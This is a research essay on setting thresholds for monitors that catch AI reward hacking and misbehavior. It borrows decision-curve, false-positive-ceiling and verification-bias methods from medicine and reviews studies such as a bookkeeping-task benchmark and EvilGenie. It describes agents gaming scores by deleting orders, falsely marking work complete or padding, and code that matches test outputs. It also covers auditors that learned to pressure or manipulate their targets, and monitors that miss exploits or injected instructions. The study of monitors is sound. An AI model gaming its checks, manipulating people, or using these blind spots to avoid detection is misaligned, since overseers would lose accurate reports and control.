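Doctors also have trouble putting a number on the harm of a missed cancer. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed inferring the relative harm of missed disease and unnecessary treatment from the risk at which a patient would choose treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, which means the doctor considers missing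 a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A developer can similarly ask how many rollouts it would read to find one failure.

The method then calculates the net benefit of a test:

net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR × w

Here w = C_FP / C_FN, which is the odds at the chosen threshold probability. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a net benefit of 60 per 100,000 rollouts is as good as catching 60 failures with no false alarms. The decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, always alongside two alternatives that need no test, treating everyone and treating no one.

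The next table does this for the example, per 100,000 rollouts. Each column heading is the cost of a miss in false alarms.

| Policy | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | 46.0 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Middle | −14.9 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Loose | −104.8 | 45.1 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Flag everything | −1,898.0 | −399.5 | 0.1 | 95.0 |

When a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the middle threshold does worse than no monitor, even though it catches 85% of failures. The strict threshold stays at or slightly below 50, so it is the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know how bad a miss would be, but it gives up a lot if misses turn out to be much worse than false alarms.

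### A ceiling on the false-positive rate

The second rule needs no cost estimates. The developer sets a maximum false-positive rate and picks the threshold that catches the most failures without exceeding it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion. On an ROC graph, the developer draws a vertical line at the limit and takes the highest point on or to the left of it. A limit of 5% leads to the middle threshold, and 1% leads to the strict one.

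*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with one rare class, gives two reasons to prefer a ceiling on false positives over the cost rule. The cost rule requires known costs, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on false positives. That guarantee matters most when a flag triggers an automatic action, such as halting a customer's session. With a ceiling, a company can promise to interrupt no more than one innocent session in 500 without deciding what a missed attack would cost.

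A ceiling still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The middle threshold makes sense only if a miss is between 137 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm. If failures become ten times as common, the same threshold makes sense only if a miss is between 14 and 50 times as bad. A developer that keeps its ceiling fixed while hacking spreads through a training run is therefore acting as if each miss mattered less and less. Under the cost rule, it would lower the threshold as failures became more common.

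If the threshold is set so that the measured rate on a sample of innocent cases is at or below the ceiling, the true rate can still be above it. In simulations in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), only about half of the classifiers set this way had a true rate below the ceiling. Leaving a margin that depends on the sample size addresses this problem.

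In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates the smallest sample that can support a given limit on the false-positive rate. If the threshold is set at the highest score among m independent innocent cases, the chance that its true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^m. Reducing that chance to 5% requires 59 cases. By the same formula, the 0.2% rate of the strict threshold would require about 1,500. One of Gao's tests, on an agent operating a web application, had only 23 independent innocent cases. That is too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms, despite an AUROC of 0.87.

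Using more data to set the threshold doesn't help if the tasks change. Gao also tested activation probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain injected instructions. Two monitors with thresholds set to keep the false alarm rate below 10% raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases, because those cases differed from the ones used to set the threshold. Each case grouped ten attempts at a task, and counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt. False alarms add up over repeated checks, so the limit has to apply to the whole unit that a reviewer reads or that a flag interrupts.

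A ceiling can also prevent a monitor from raising any alerts if its scores are too coarse. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested a system that warns of failures while an agent is still working, and 25 of 48 runs produced no alerts at a 10% ceiling. In those runs, so many successful attempts reached the highest risk level that flagging that level would have exceeded the ceiling.

### A fixed number of reviews

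If people read every flag, the limit is usually the number of cases they can get through. Provost and Fawcett call this the workforce utilization problem. A team that can read K cases a day needs a threshold that satisfies

(failures × TPR) + (innocent cases × FPR) ≤ K

In the example, a team that can read 300 rollouts a day can use only the strict threshold, which produces 250 flags. If the monitor's scores are fine-grained, the simplest method is to sort the rollouts by score and read the top 300. If only the three thresholds are available, the developer can use the 50 spare reviews by applying the middle threshold to a random 1% of rollouts. That would find only about one more failure every three days.

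At the lower thresholds, the monitor catches more failures, but the same team would find at most a tenth as many because it has time to review only 300 flags a day. Reviewers picking flags at random would find about 5 failures a day among 5,080 flags, and about 3 among 10,085.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also start from a fixed budget for false positives, but they express it as a percentage and compare monitors at a false-positive rate below 10%. That works for a benchmark, but a review team has to multiply the percentage by its traffic to find its workload. On 99,900 innocent rollouts, a 10% rate produces 9,990 false alarms, more than 30 times what the 300-case team can read. If the traffic doubles, even the strict threshold produces 500 flags.

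Pramod and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the first flag comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the tool call that completes the attack. This timing matters for monitors on live systems. A company can't recall stolen data, so a flag that waits in a queue until the next day may help little. For such failures, review capacity depends on how fast reviewers respond as well as on how many cases they can read.

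Capacity also changes how much a better monitor is worth. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) calculates the "realized net benefit" of a model that recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are available. The limit reduced the benefit and changed the best way to allocate beds. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of the loss, though each false positive then cost more. In the monitoring example, if a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the middle threshold has a net benefit of 60 when every alert is reviewed, but the team that can review only 300 cases gets 49 from the strict threshold.

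### Why AUROC can favor the wrong monitor

All three rules depend on one point of the ROC curve, whereas AUROC averages over the whole curve. The 300-case team can use only the part of the curve with false-positive rates below 0.2%, which contributes at most 0.002 to a monitor's AUROC.

Provost and Fawcett give an example with 100 cases, half of them positive. One ranking puts 20 positives at the top, another puts 20 negatives at the bottom, and both order the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.70, but their ROC curves cross. The first is better for anyone who will examine fewer than 50 cases, and the second for anyone who will examine more.

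When failures are rare, a similar pair of curves can reverse the ranking. Suppose monitor A identifies 40% of failures with certainty, monitor B identifies half of the harmless rollouts with certainty, and each scores all other rollouts at random.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| True-positive rate at 0.2% false positives | 40% | 0.4% |
| Failures found in 300 reviews (of 100) | 40 | 0.6 |
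| True-positive rate at 50% false positives | 70% | 100% |

The curves cross at a false-positive rate of 29%. Monitor B has the higher AUROC because it catches more failures at every false-positive rate above that. It becomes the better choice only if a miss is more than about 830 times as bad as a false alarm, and the developer would then have to flag half of all rollouts.

The curves of different algorithms often cross. Provost and Fawcett review a study of six learning algorithms on six medical datasets in which no algorithm had the best curve throughout on any dataset. In their own study with Ron Kohavi, a single algorithm was best throughout on only one of ten datasets. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes the judgment that a measure averaging over all possible costs is "worthless" if the developer knows on which side of the crossing point its costs lie.

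The same problem occurs with real monitors. One of Gao's probes on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instructions. The test was small and used a single type of attack, so it doesn't show that probes fail in general. In a different test, probes predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. Training a probe to do well at false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of refusals it caught at the 10% threshold from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a version trained for a 5% rate caught fewer refusals than before.

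AUROC also doesn't measure whether a monitor's probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk is 4% and might skip the biopsy. A developer that applies the cost rule to a monitor's probabilities needs them to be accurate as well as correctly ordered.

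### Twenty-two AI monitors compared

Some monitors have no threshold to adjust because they return only a yes-or-no verdict. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues asked 22 AI models for such a verdict on whether an answer showed misbehavior. The 3,010 answers came in pairs, one benign and one misbehaving response to the same task. The misbehavior covered safety and permission violations, answers swayed by a misleading cue, and gaming of the task's evaluation.

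The study reports the miss rate (one minus the true-positive rate) and the false-alarm rate. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54. This correlation is only moderate, and it is across different models, not across thresholds on one model. Many models were worse than some other model on both measures, so a developer using one of them could lower both rates by switching. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the models that best balanced the two rates.

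Changing the prompt usually reduced one type of error but increased the other. The table compares asking the monitor for only a verdict with asking it to quote evidence as well.

| Monitor | Miss rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with evidence | False-alarm rate, verdict only | False-alarm rate, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
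| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting "mainly shifts the operating point". Qwen3-14B is an exception, since it improved slightly on both measures.

On the example's 100,000 rollouts, Gemini-2.5-Flash would catch 85 failures and raise about 36,000 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate of 36% looks tolerable on this benchmark because half of the samples are misbehavior. Asking it for evidence would catch 8 more failures but raise roughly 22,000 more false alarms, or about 2,750 for each additional failure caught. These are cheap models, most of them from 2025, and many of the benign answers were chosen to resemble misbehavior, so ordinary rollouts might trigger fewer alarms. Even so, the false-alarm rates would have to fall by a factor of more than 100 to suit a team that reads 300 cases.

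Training a monitor can lower both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, but only on failures like those it was trained on. After training on examples of insecure code, a small Qwen model's miss rate on similar code fell from 59% to zero and its false-alarm rate fell from 29% to 3%. On code that gamed its evaluation, the failure closest to reward hacking, the model's miss rate rose from 49% to 86%.

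### When a miss would be catastrophic

If one missed failure could do enormous harm, it seems the developer should flag everything, however many false alarms result. The cost rule gives the same answer once a miss is more than about 18,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Similarly, in the prostate example of Vickers and colleagues, a patient who would accept a biopsy at a cancer risk below 2% or 3% does better to have one straight away than to rely on the prediction model. They consider a threshold that low unlikely for prostate biopsies, which are painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin cancer, where a biopsy is much safer.

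This argument assumes that a flag prevents the harm, but when flags go to people, a flag can do so only if someone reads it. If the developer flags all 100,000 rollouts and its team reads 300 of them, the team will find about one failure every three days, compared with 50 a day at the strict threshold. The low-prevalence effect would probably also make reviewers miss more of the failures they did read, since only one case in a thousand would be a failure instead of one in five.

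If the number of reviews is fixed, the cost of a miss doesn't affect which rollouts to review. Reviewing those most likely to be failures finds the most failures, whether a miss is as bad as ten false alarms or ten million. A high cost of misses does justify more reviews. Moving from the strict to the middle threshold takes 138 reviews for each additional failure found, which is well worth it if a miss is as bad as 18,000 false alarms. The developer could hire more reviewers or, as a later section describes, use cheaper automated checks to filter the flags before people review them.

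The argument is stronger when some failures are much worse than others. Elkan notes that approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the right threshold depends on its size. A developer can likewise rank rollouts by the probability of failure times the harm a failure would do. If failures are 100 times as harmful in rollouts where the model can reach live systems, a rollout there with a 0.2% chance of failure ranks equally with one elsewhere with a 20% chance. This justifies a much lower threshold for a small, dangerous group of rollouts, which a team may be able to read in full.

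When flags trigger an automatic action, such as pausing the model, limited reviewer attention is not a reason to avoid flagging everything. Flagging everything would then prevent every failure by stopping all the work. That is sometimes the right decision, but a developer can make it without a monitor.

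## Honest failures that look like cheating

Every rule for choosing a threshold uses the monitor's false-positive rate, which depends on the innocent cases the monitor is run on and rises when they resemble true failures. In training, the most confusing innocent cases are often honest failures, in which the model attempted the task and got it wrong without gaming the score. A hack and an honest mistake can both produce code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

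### The spectrum effect

The accuracy of a medical test varies with the mix of people who take it, which researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that few markers are specific to one disease, so conditions similar to the target disease cause false positives. For example, a blood marker for heart failure can also be high in people with kidney failure.

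In one hypothetical example, a doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with cold symptoms, 10% of whom have such an infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test classified 97% of each group correctly. On those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection. Another study tested the general population, where the test caught 72% of infections and wrongly flagged 8% of everyone else. On those figures, the chance is 50%. The prevalence is 10% in both calculations, but the likelihood ratio is 32 in the first and 9 in the second. It is higher in the first because the orthopaedic patients had little reason to have a sore throat, so they were easy to tell apart from the infected patients.

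*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) calls such comparison groups the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies in which designs that recruited sick and healthy people separately overstated a test's performance threefold.

A monitor's benchmark can have the same flaw. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, for example, set its 2% false-positive rate on honest passes alone, and the rate on honest failures could be much higher. If a share h of the innocent rollouts are honest failures, the overall rate is

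FPR = h × (rate on honest failures) + (1 − h) × (rate on honest successes)

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of honest successes and 20% of honest failures. On a benchmark where 10% of honest attempts fail, its false-positive rate is 2.9%. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, about 65% of honest attempts failed, so the same monitor at the same threshold would have a false-positive rate of 13.4%. As the model learned to solve more problems, the rate would fall even if the monitor stayed the same.

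A developer can avoid some of these false alarms by checking only rollouts that scored well, since a rollout that fails its tests gets little reward anyway. The remaining honest failures are those that scored better than they deserved, and they are the hardest to tell from hacks.

The spectrum effect can also work in a developer's favor. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease that becomes rarer because the whole population moves further from the diagnostic cut-off. Fewer healthy people were near the cut-off, so false positives became less common, but the remaining cases were milder and the test missed a larger share of them. Similarly, a monitor moved from a benchmark full of hacks to ordinary use might raise fewer false alarms than expected but also catch a smaller share of failures.

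### Sixty attempts at a bookkeeping task

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which cheating and honest failure can produce the same score. An AI agent receives fictional orders and delivery records. For each of four required orders, it has to record what was delivered, cite the right evidence and mark the order complete. It then submits a report. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its submitted list that it has marked complete. By design, one tool lets the agent remove required orders from the list, and another lets it mark an order complete without doing the work.

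A version with six orders shows why the score can't separate the two:

| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six, made mistakes in three, marked all complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Did three, marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Did three, removed the other three from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Kezendirane uses the last column to label episodes. A program replays the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the simulator and checks for either kind of manipulation. It then repairs the final state by restoring removed orders or clearing unsupported completion marks, and recalculates the score. If the score drops, the exploit worked. An honest failure has nothing to repair. The labels describe behavior, so an agent that removed an order out of confusion would still count as having tried an exploit.

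The main test used 60 episodes by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that nobody had told to cheat. It attempted an exploit in 14 episodes, and 12 of those attempts raised its score. Another 35 were honest failures, and in 29 of those the visible score exceeded the real progress. Nine were honest successes. Kezendirane excluded the remaining two because the agent had tried an exploit reserved for a separate test.

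The monitors were AI models that read the agent's report, a log of its actions and a list of the resulting changes. They rated how suspicious each episode was from 0 to 1, with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for flagging it. The checklist prompt defined manipulation as the two known exploits and told the monitor to list any instances before rating the episode. The effect prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

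| Monitor | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, effect prompt | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checklist prompt | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect prompt | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checklist prompt | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUROC compares the exploits with only the 29 honest failures whose scores were too high. The fixed rules did best because they check for the same two actions that define the labels.

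### Moving along a tradeoff or improving it

Switching to the checklist prompt raised the number of exploits the small Llama monitor caught from 4 to 13, but it also raised false alarms on honest failures from 0 to 20. If Llama's prompt were chosen at random for each episode, with the checklist prompt used five times out of nine, Llama would catch 9 exploits on average and flag about 11 honest failures. Gemini with the effect prompt also caught 9 exploits but flagged only one honest failure. Changing the small monitor's prompt mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms, whereas the more capable model offered a better tradeoff.

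This comparison is tentative because it rests on only 14 exploits. The 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93, which includes Llama's 0.70 (the next section covers such intervals). It's also unclear why Gemini scored higher. The reason may be that Gemini is better at the tasks themselves, since it completed 9 of 10 as the agent and Llama completed 2 of 10, but the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

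Giving the small monitor more evidence didn't solve its problem either. With the checklist prompt but without the list of changes, it caught 10 exploits and flagged 10 honest failures. With the list, it caught 13 exploits and flagged 20 honest failures.

Honest failures explain only part of these false alarms. In a larger study with a different agent, the Llama monitor with the checklist prompt flagged 77 of 162 honest failures (48%) and 39 of 113 honest successes (35%). In all but two of those failures, the visible score understated the agent's real progress, so the monitor wasn't reacting mainly to inflated scores. The agent had typically done correct work and not marked it complete.

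### An exploit missing from the prompts

An agent can also raise its score by adding orders that nobody asked for and completing them. If it has finished two of its four required orders, adding and completing two more raises its score from 50% to 67%. This trick appears in neither the prompts nor the fixed rules.

Kezendirane scripted 25 episodes of padding and 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. Gemini flagged none of the padding, even with the effect prompt. Its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders, but it treated the episodes as incomplete work.

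Gemini also raised more false alarms on this set. With the effect prompt and no list of changes, it flagged 3 of the 35 honest failures in the main test (9%), but 7 of 25 here (28%). The samples are small, but this is the pattern we would expect from the spectrum effect when the innocent cases change.

The Llama monitor, reading the log without the list of changes, flagged all 25 padding episodes and none of the honest failures. But all 25 of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders, when it had added optional ones. A human reviewer who checked such an explanation against the log could easily dismiss a correct flag. With the list of changes, the monitor still flagged all the padding episodes, but it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

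A developer could combine fixed rules for known exploits with an AI monitor for the rest. In the main test, Gemini and the rules together caught all 14 exploits with one false alarm, but neither would have caught the padding.

### Training an auditor on innocent targets

Training on innocent cases is another way to reduce false alarms. For this reason, the AI auditors that Rosu and Wang described on Anthropic's alignment blog in October 2026 needed some targets without hidden behaviors. The training also changed how the auditors worked. One early version, rewarded for how concerning its findings looked, learned to pressure targets into confessing. Another, given an all-or-nothing reward, became aggressive and manipulative. The best auditor instead ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's answers. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Claude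 Opus 4.6, a larger model, so learning to clear innocent targets didn't stop it from becoming a good investigator.

Its near-perfect score for avoiding false positives was measured on a particular set of innocent cases, and a model that is merely confused or evasive might be harder to recognize as innocent.

### When reviewers disagree about the label

Kezendirane could settle each label by replaying the episode, but in most tasks someone has to judge whether the model cheated. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI judges agree. Agents received data and had to build models that predict a target value. Each task had a planted shortcut that improved the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each of 1,258 runs was reward hacking.

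The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one of the three tasks, the judges' kappa was only 0.52. The labels in this task were coin flips, so no honest method could expect to score above 50%, and the judges had to decide whether a higher score came from luck or from fitting the public test. This can be hard to tell, because the smallest version had only 20 test rows, and random guessing would get at least 60% of them right about a quarter of the time. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges' different thresholds for noise.

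Claude flagged 49 of the 420 runs on this task and GPT flagged 88, with 41 in common. If GPT's verdicts are correct, Claude caught 47% of the hacks with a false-positive rate of about 2%. If Claude's are correct, GPT caught 84% with a false-positive rate of about 13%. Someone has to decide which runs were hacks before we can tell which judge is less accurate.

Uncertainty remains even with human labels. People annotated 31 cases, chosen mostly because they were difficult. After excluding unclear verdicts, each AI judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. Even when the two judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases. Two AI judges can therefore agree on a label that a person rejects, but these figures don't estimate accuracy on ordinary runs.

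Some disagreement between AI judges is only about how suspicious an attempt must be before they flag it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) compared four AI judges on 2,272 attempts at operations tasks and found that they agreed more on which attempts were relatively suspicious than on how to label them. A developer can reduce this kind of disagreement by setting each judge's threshold separately.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern among three AI reviewers who saw only an agent's code and reported score. Their agreement on whether to flag a submission had a kappa of 0.82 in one experiment and 0.76 in another. Kappa fell to 0.63 and 0.60 when they had to choose between "hack", "attempted hack", "honest" and "uncertain".

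The panel flagged none of 102 honest submissions, but 32 of these were reference solutions, which are probably much easier to clear than an agent's clumsy attempt. In a further test, the reviewers saw the full record of 40 supposedly honest runs and flagged two. Separate AI labellers, also using the full record, classed both runs as hacks, so Huang and colleagues reclassified them, which changed the false-positive rate from 2 in 40 to 0 in 38. The new labels may well be right, but if AI labellers and AI reviewers make the same mistakes, relabelling will make the reviewers look better than they are.

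Disputes also affect the count of missed hacks. The reviewers had cleared 33 confirmed hacks after seeing only the code and score, and they still cleared 12 of those after seeing the full record. For three of the 12, their explanations described a legitimate improvement to a mathematical guarantee. Excluding those three lowers the share still cleared from 36% (12 of 33) to 30% (9 of 30).

Benchmark developers may drop disputed cases. Deshpande and colleagues, for example, removed transcripts if annotators strongly disagreed in their ratings, which covered how realistic the hacks were. In medicine, dropping ambiguous results makes tests look better. Pavlou and colleagues describe an analysis of heart scans with an AUROC of 0.93 when unreadable results counted against the test and 0.96 to 0.99 under other approaches. They recommend reporting ambiguous results in a separate row, which would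 work equally well for monitors.

### Code that recognizes the test

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents contest problems along with files containing some of the tests. The tests for one problem required an exact number of decimal places, which varied arbitrarily from answer to answer. Claude wrote a program that calculated the answer and then compared it with known test outputs. For example, if the result was almost exactly 33.4, the program printed "33.4".

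The GPT-5 judge flagged the program, but Gabor and colleagues overruled it because the program solved the problem and used the test outputs only to get the formatting right.

Other reasonable definitions would count this program as a hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had its monitor flag any solution that copies specific values from the visible tests, which this program does. Under Kezendirane's repair method, it would probably count as a hack too, since deleting the special cases would make it fail tests it now passes. But that second result assumes the tests measure something the program ought to get right, and arbitrary formatting arguably isn't part of the problem.

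Gabor and colleagues' verdict seems right if the question is whether the model avoided the work. The case for flagging the program is stronger when the monitor is used in training, because rewarding the program could also reinforce the habit of copying test outputs into code.

Hidden tests don't reliably distinguish honest failures from cheating. Gabor and colleagues found 14 solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of these were honest failures, three because the program was too slow and one because it didn't handle an unusual input.

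GPT-5 and the researchers disagreed much more often when the task itself was flawed. Their verdicts differed on 4 of 18 submissions to problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the stated rules, compared with 1 of 290 where the tests were sound. People reviewed mainly the submissions that a detector had flagged, so they may have missed some errors. Fixing the tests would prevent some false alarms that changing the threshold cannot.

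The definition can also change the measured prevalence severalfold. Some programs solve small inputs properly and return a fixed guess, such as zero, for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristic solutions and consider them undesirable but not blatant reward hacking. GPT-5 judged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs to be reward hacking in the strict sense, and 25.3% with heuristic solutions included. A monitor that flagged exactly the runs in the larger group would have no false positives under the broad definition, but under the strict one its false-positive rate would be 22% and more than four in five of its flags would be wrong.

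## Estimating error rates from few known failures

To choose a threshold, a developer needs to know what share of innocent cases the monitor flags (the false-positive rate) and what share of true failures it catches (recall). Both are hard to measure, even when everyone agrees on the labels. Showing that the false-positive rate is very low takes a huge number of innocent cases, and recall can be measured only on true failures, of which the developer may have only a handful.

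### How many innocent cases are enough?

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on n innocent cases. If its true false-positive rate is r, the chance of that happening is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that leaves at least a 5% chance solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if there are no false alarms in n cases, we can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule to calculate an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

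Showing a false-positive rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 verified innocent cases with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. Published tests are much smaller. The panel of AI reviewers that flagged none of 102 honest submissions could still have a false-positive rate of almost 3%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* had 187 innocent episodes for one benchmark and 596 for the other. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, this would only show that its false-positive rate was below 1.6% on the first benchmark and 0.5% on the second.

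To verify 30,000 cases, people need to read only the flagged ones, because an unflagged case can't be a false alarm and, if failures are rare, nearly all unflagged cases contain no failures. A harder problem is that the cases may not be independent. Wong and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at every prompt, so 30,000 of their rollouts would cover only 1,875 prompts. If the monitor's mistakes depend mostly on the prompt, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is closer to 3/1,875, or 0.16%, than to 0.01%.

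### Nine failures caught out of 14

In Kezendirane's bookkeeping task, the better AI monitor caught 9 of 14 exploits, or 64%. The 95% interval for its true recall runs from 39% to 84%. That interval contains every rate r that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 64%, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/14). Narrowing it to about five points either side would take roughly 350 failures. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would take about 350,000 rollouts to produce that many.

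An interval this wide can make it unclear which threshold to choose. Suppose the developer with 100,000 rollouts a day and 100 true failures knows of 14 past failures. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches five more of the 14, a gain of 36 percentage points with an interval from 16 to 61. The move also adds 4,795 false alarms a day. At the top of the interval, the move is worthwhile if a miss is more than 78 times as bad as a false alarm, but at the bottom, a miss must be more than 294 times as bad.

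### Misses that nobody looks for

These intervals assume that the known failures are a fair sample of all failures, but they often aren't, because people mostly check the cases a monitor has flagged. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients scanned for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

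| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found among them suggest about 50 among all 400. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same correction raises the specificity from 58% to 91%. The scan therefore misses many more cancers, and has a much lower false alarm rate, than the uncorrected figures suggest.

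A developer that reads only flagged rollouts knows only about the failures its monitor caught, so the monitor's recall appears to be 100%.

A benchmark can have a milder form of the same bias. METR's MALT dataset leaves out any natural reward hacks that METR's searches missed, and a monitor that relies on the same signs as those searches would probably miss them too. The monitor's recall on the 103 hacks that METR found may therefore be higher than its recall on all natural hacks.

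### Random checks of unflagged cases

Reviewers can estimate how many failures the monitor missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged cases and dividing the number of misses they find by the sampling rate. If they read 5% of the unflagged cases, each miss they find counts as 20.

At the middle threshold, the example developer has 5,080 flags containing 85 failures, and 94,920 unflagged rollouts containing 15 misses. A 5% sample is 4,746 rollouts, almost as many as all the flags, and it contains 0.75 misses on average. The true recall is 85%, but the estimate depends heavily on luck:

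| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 20 | 81% |
| 2 | 13% | 40 | 68% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 60 or more | 59% or less |

Nearly half the time, reviewers read 4,746 innocent rollouts, find no misses, and estimate recall at 100%. By the rule of three, a sample with no misses is compatible with up to about 60 misses overall, so the developer can conclude only that recall is probably above 59%.

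Medical screening has the same weakness. In the cancer example, the corrected recall rises from 77% to 87% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan find one cancer instead of two. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had their diagnosis checked, mostly those with high test results. The test's true AUROC was 0.75. The corrected estimates averaged close to that, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, roughly as imprecise as a study of 100 people who all had their diagnosis checked.

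Reading more unflagged rollouts improves the estimate only if it uncovers more misses. Cronin and Vickers looked at a published study of heart scans that had found 32 misses. The corrected recall would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40, only a small difference. The example developer would have to read two-thirds of its unflagged rollouts to expect to find even ten misses.

Sampling suspicious cases more heavily finds more misses for the same effort. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Each item's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a separate model. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by that chance, so sampling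 risky items more heavily doesn't bias the result. In three policy areas, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in samples drawn this way as in samples based on views alone.

A gain of that size would raise the expected number of misses found from 0.75 to between 4.5 and 8. The developer should expect a smaller gain, because the monitor has already removed the highest-scoring rollouts and the misses are failures it scored low. Scores from a different kind of monitor might help more. Sampling some cases lightly can also make the estimate much too high. If people read 1% of the rollouts that look safest and find one miss there, it counts as 100, more than six times the true total.

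Pinterest has an AI model label the sample, which costs about 95% less than human review, and checks its labels against those of experts. For very rare failures, though, the labeller's own mistakes can swamp the result. A labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would report about five imaginary misses in the 4,746 rollouts, so people would have to confirm every miss it reported. (The next section covers OpenAI's own random sampling.)

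### Importance sampling for rare hacks

A developer can estimate the rate of a rare failure by deliberately provoking it and then correcting the estimate for the provocation, a method called importance sampling. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used it to estimate how often GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, would hack coding tests while hacks were still rare. The tests contained planted loopholes.

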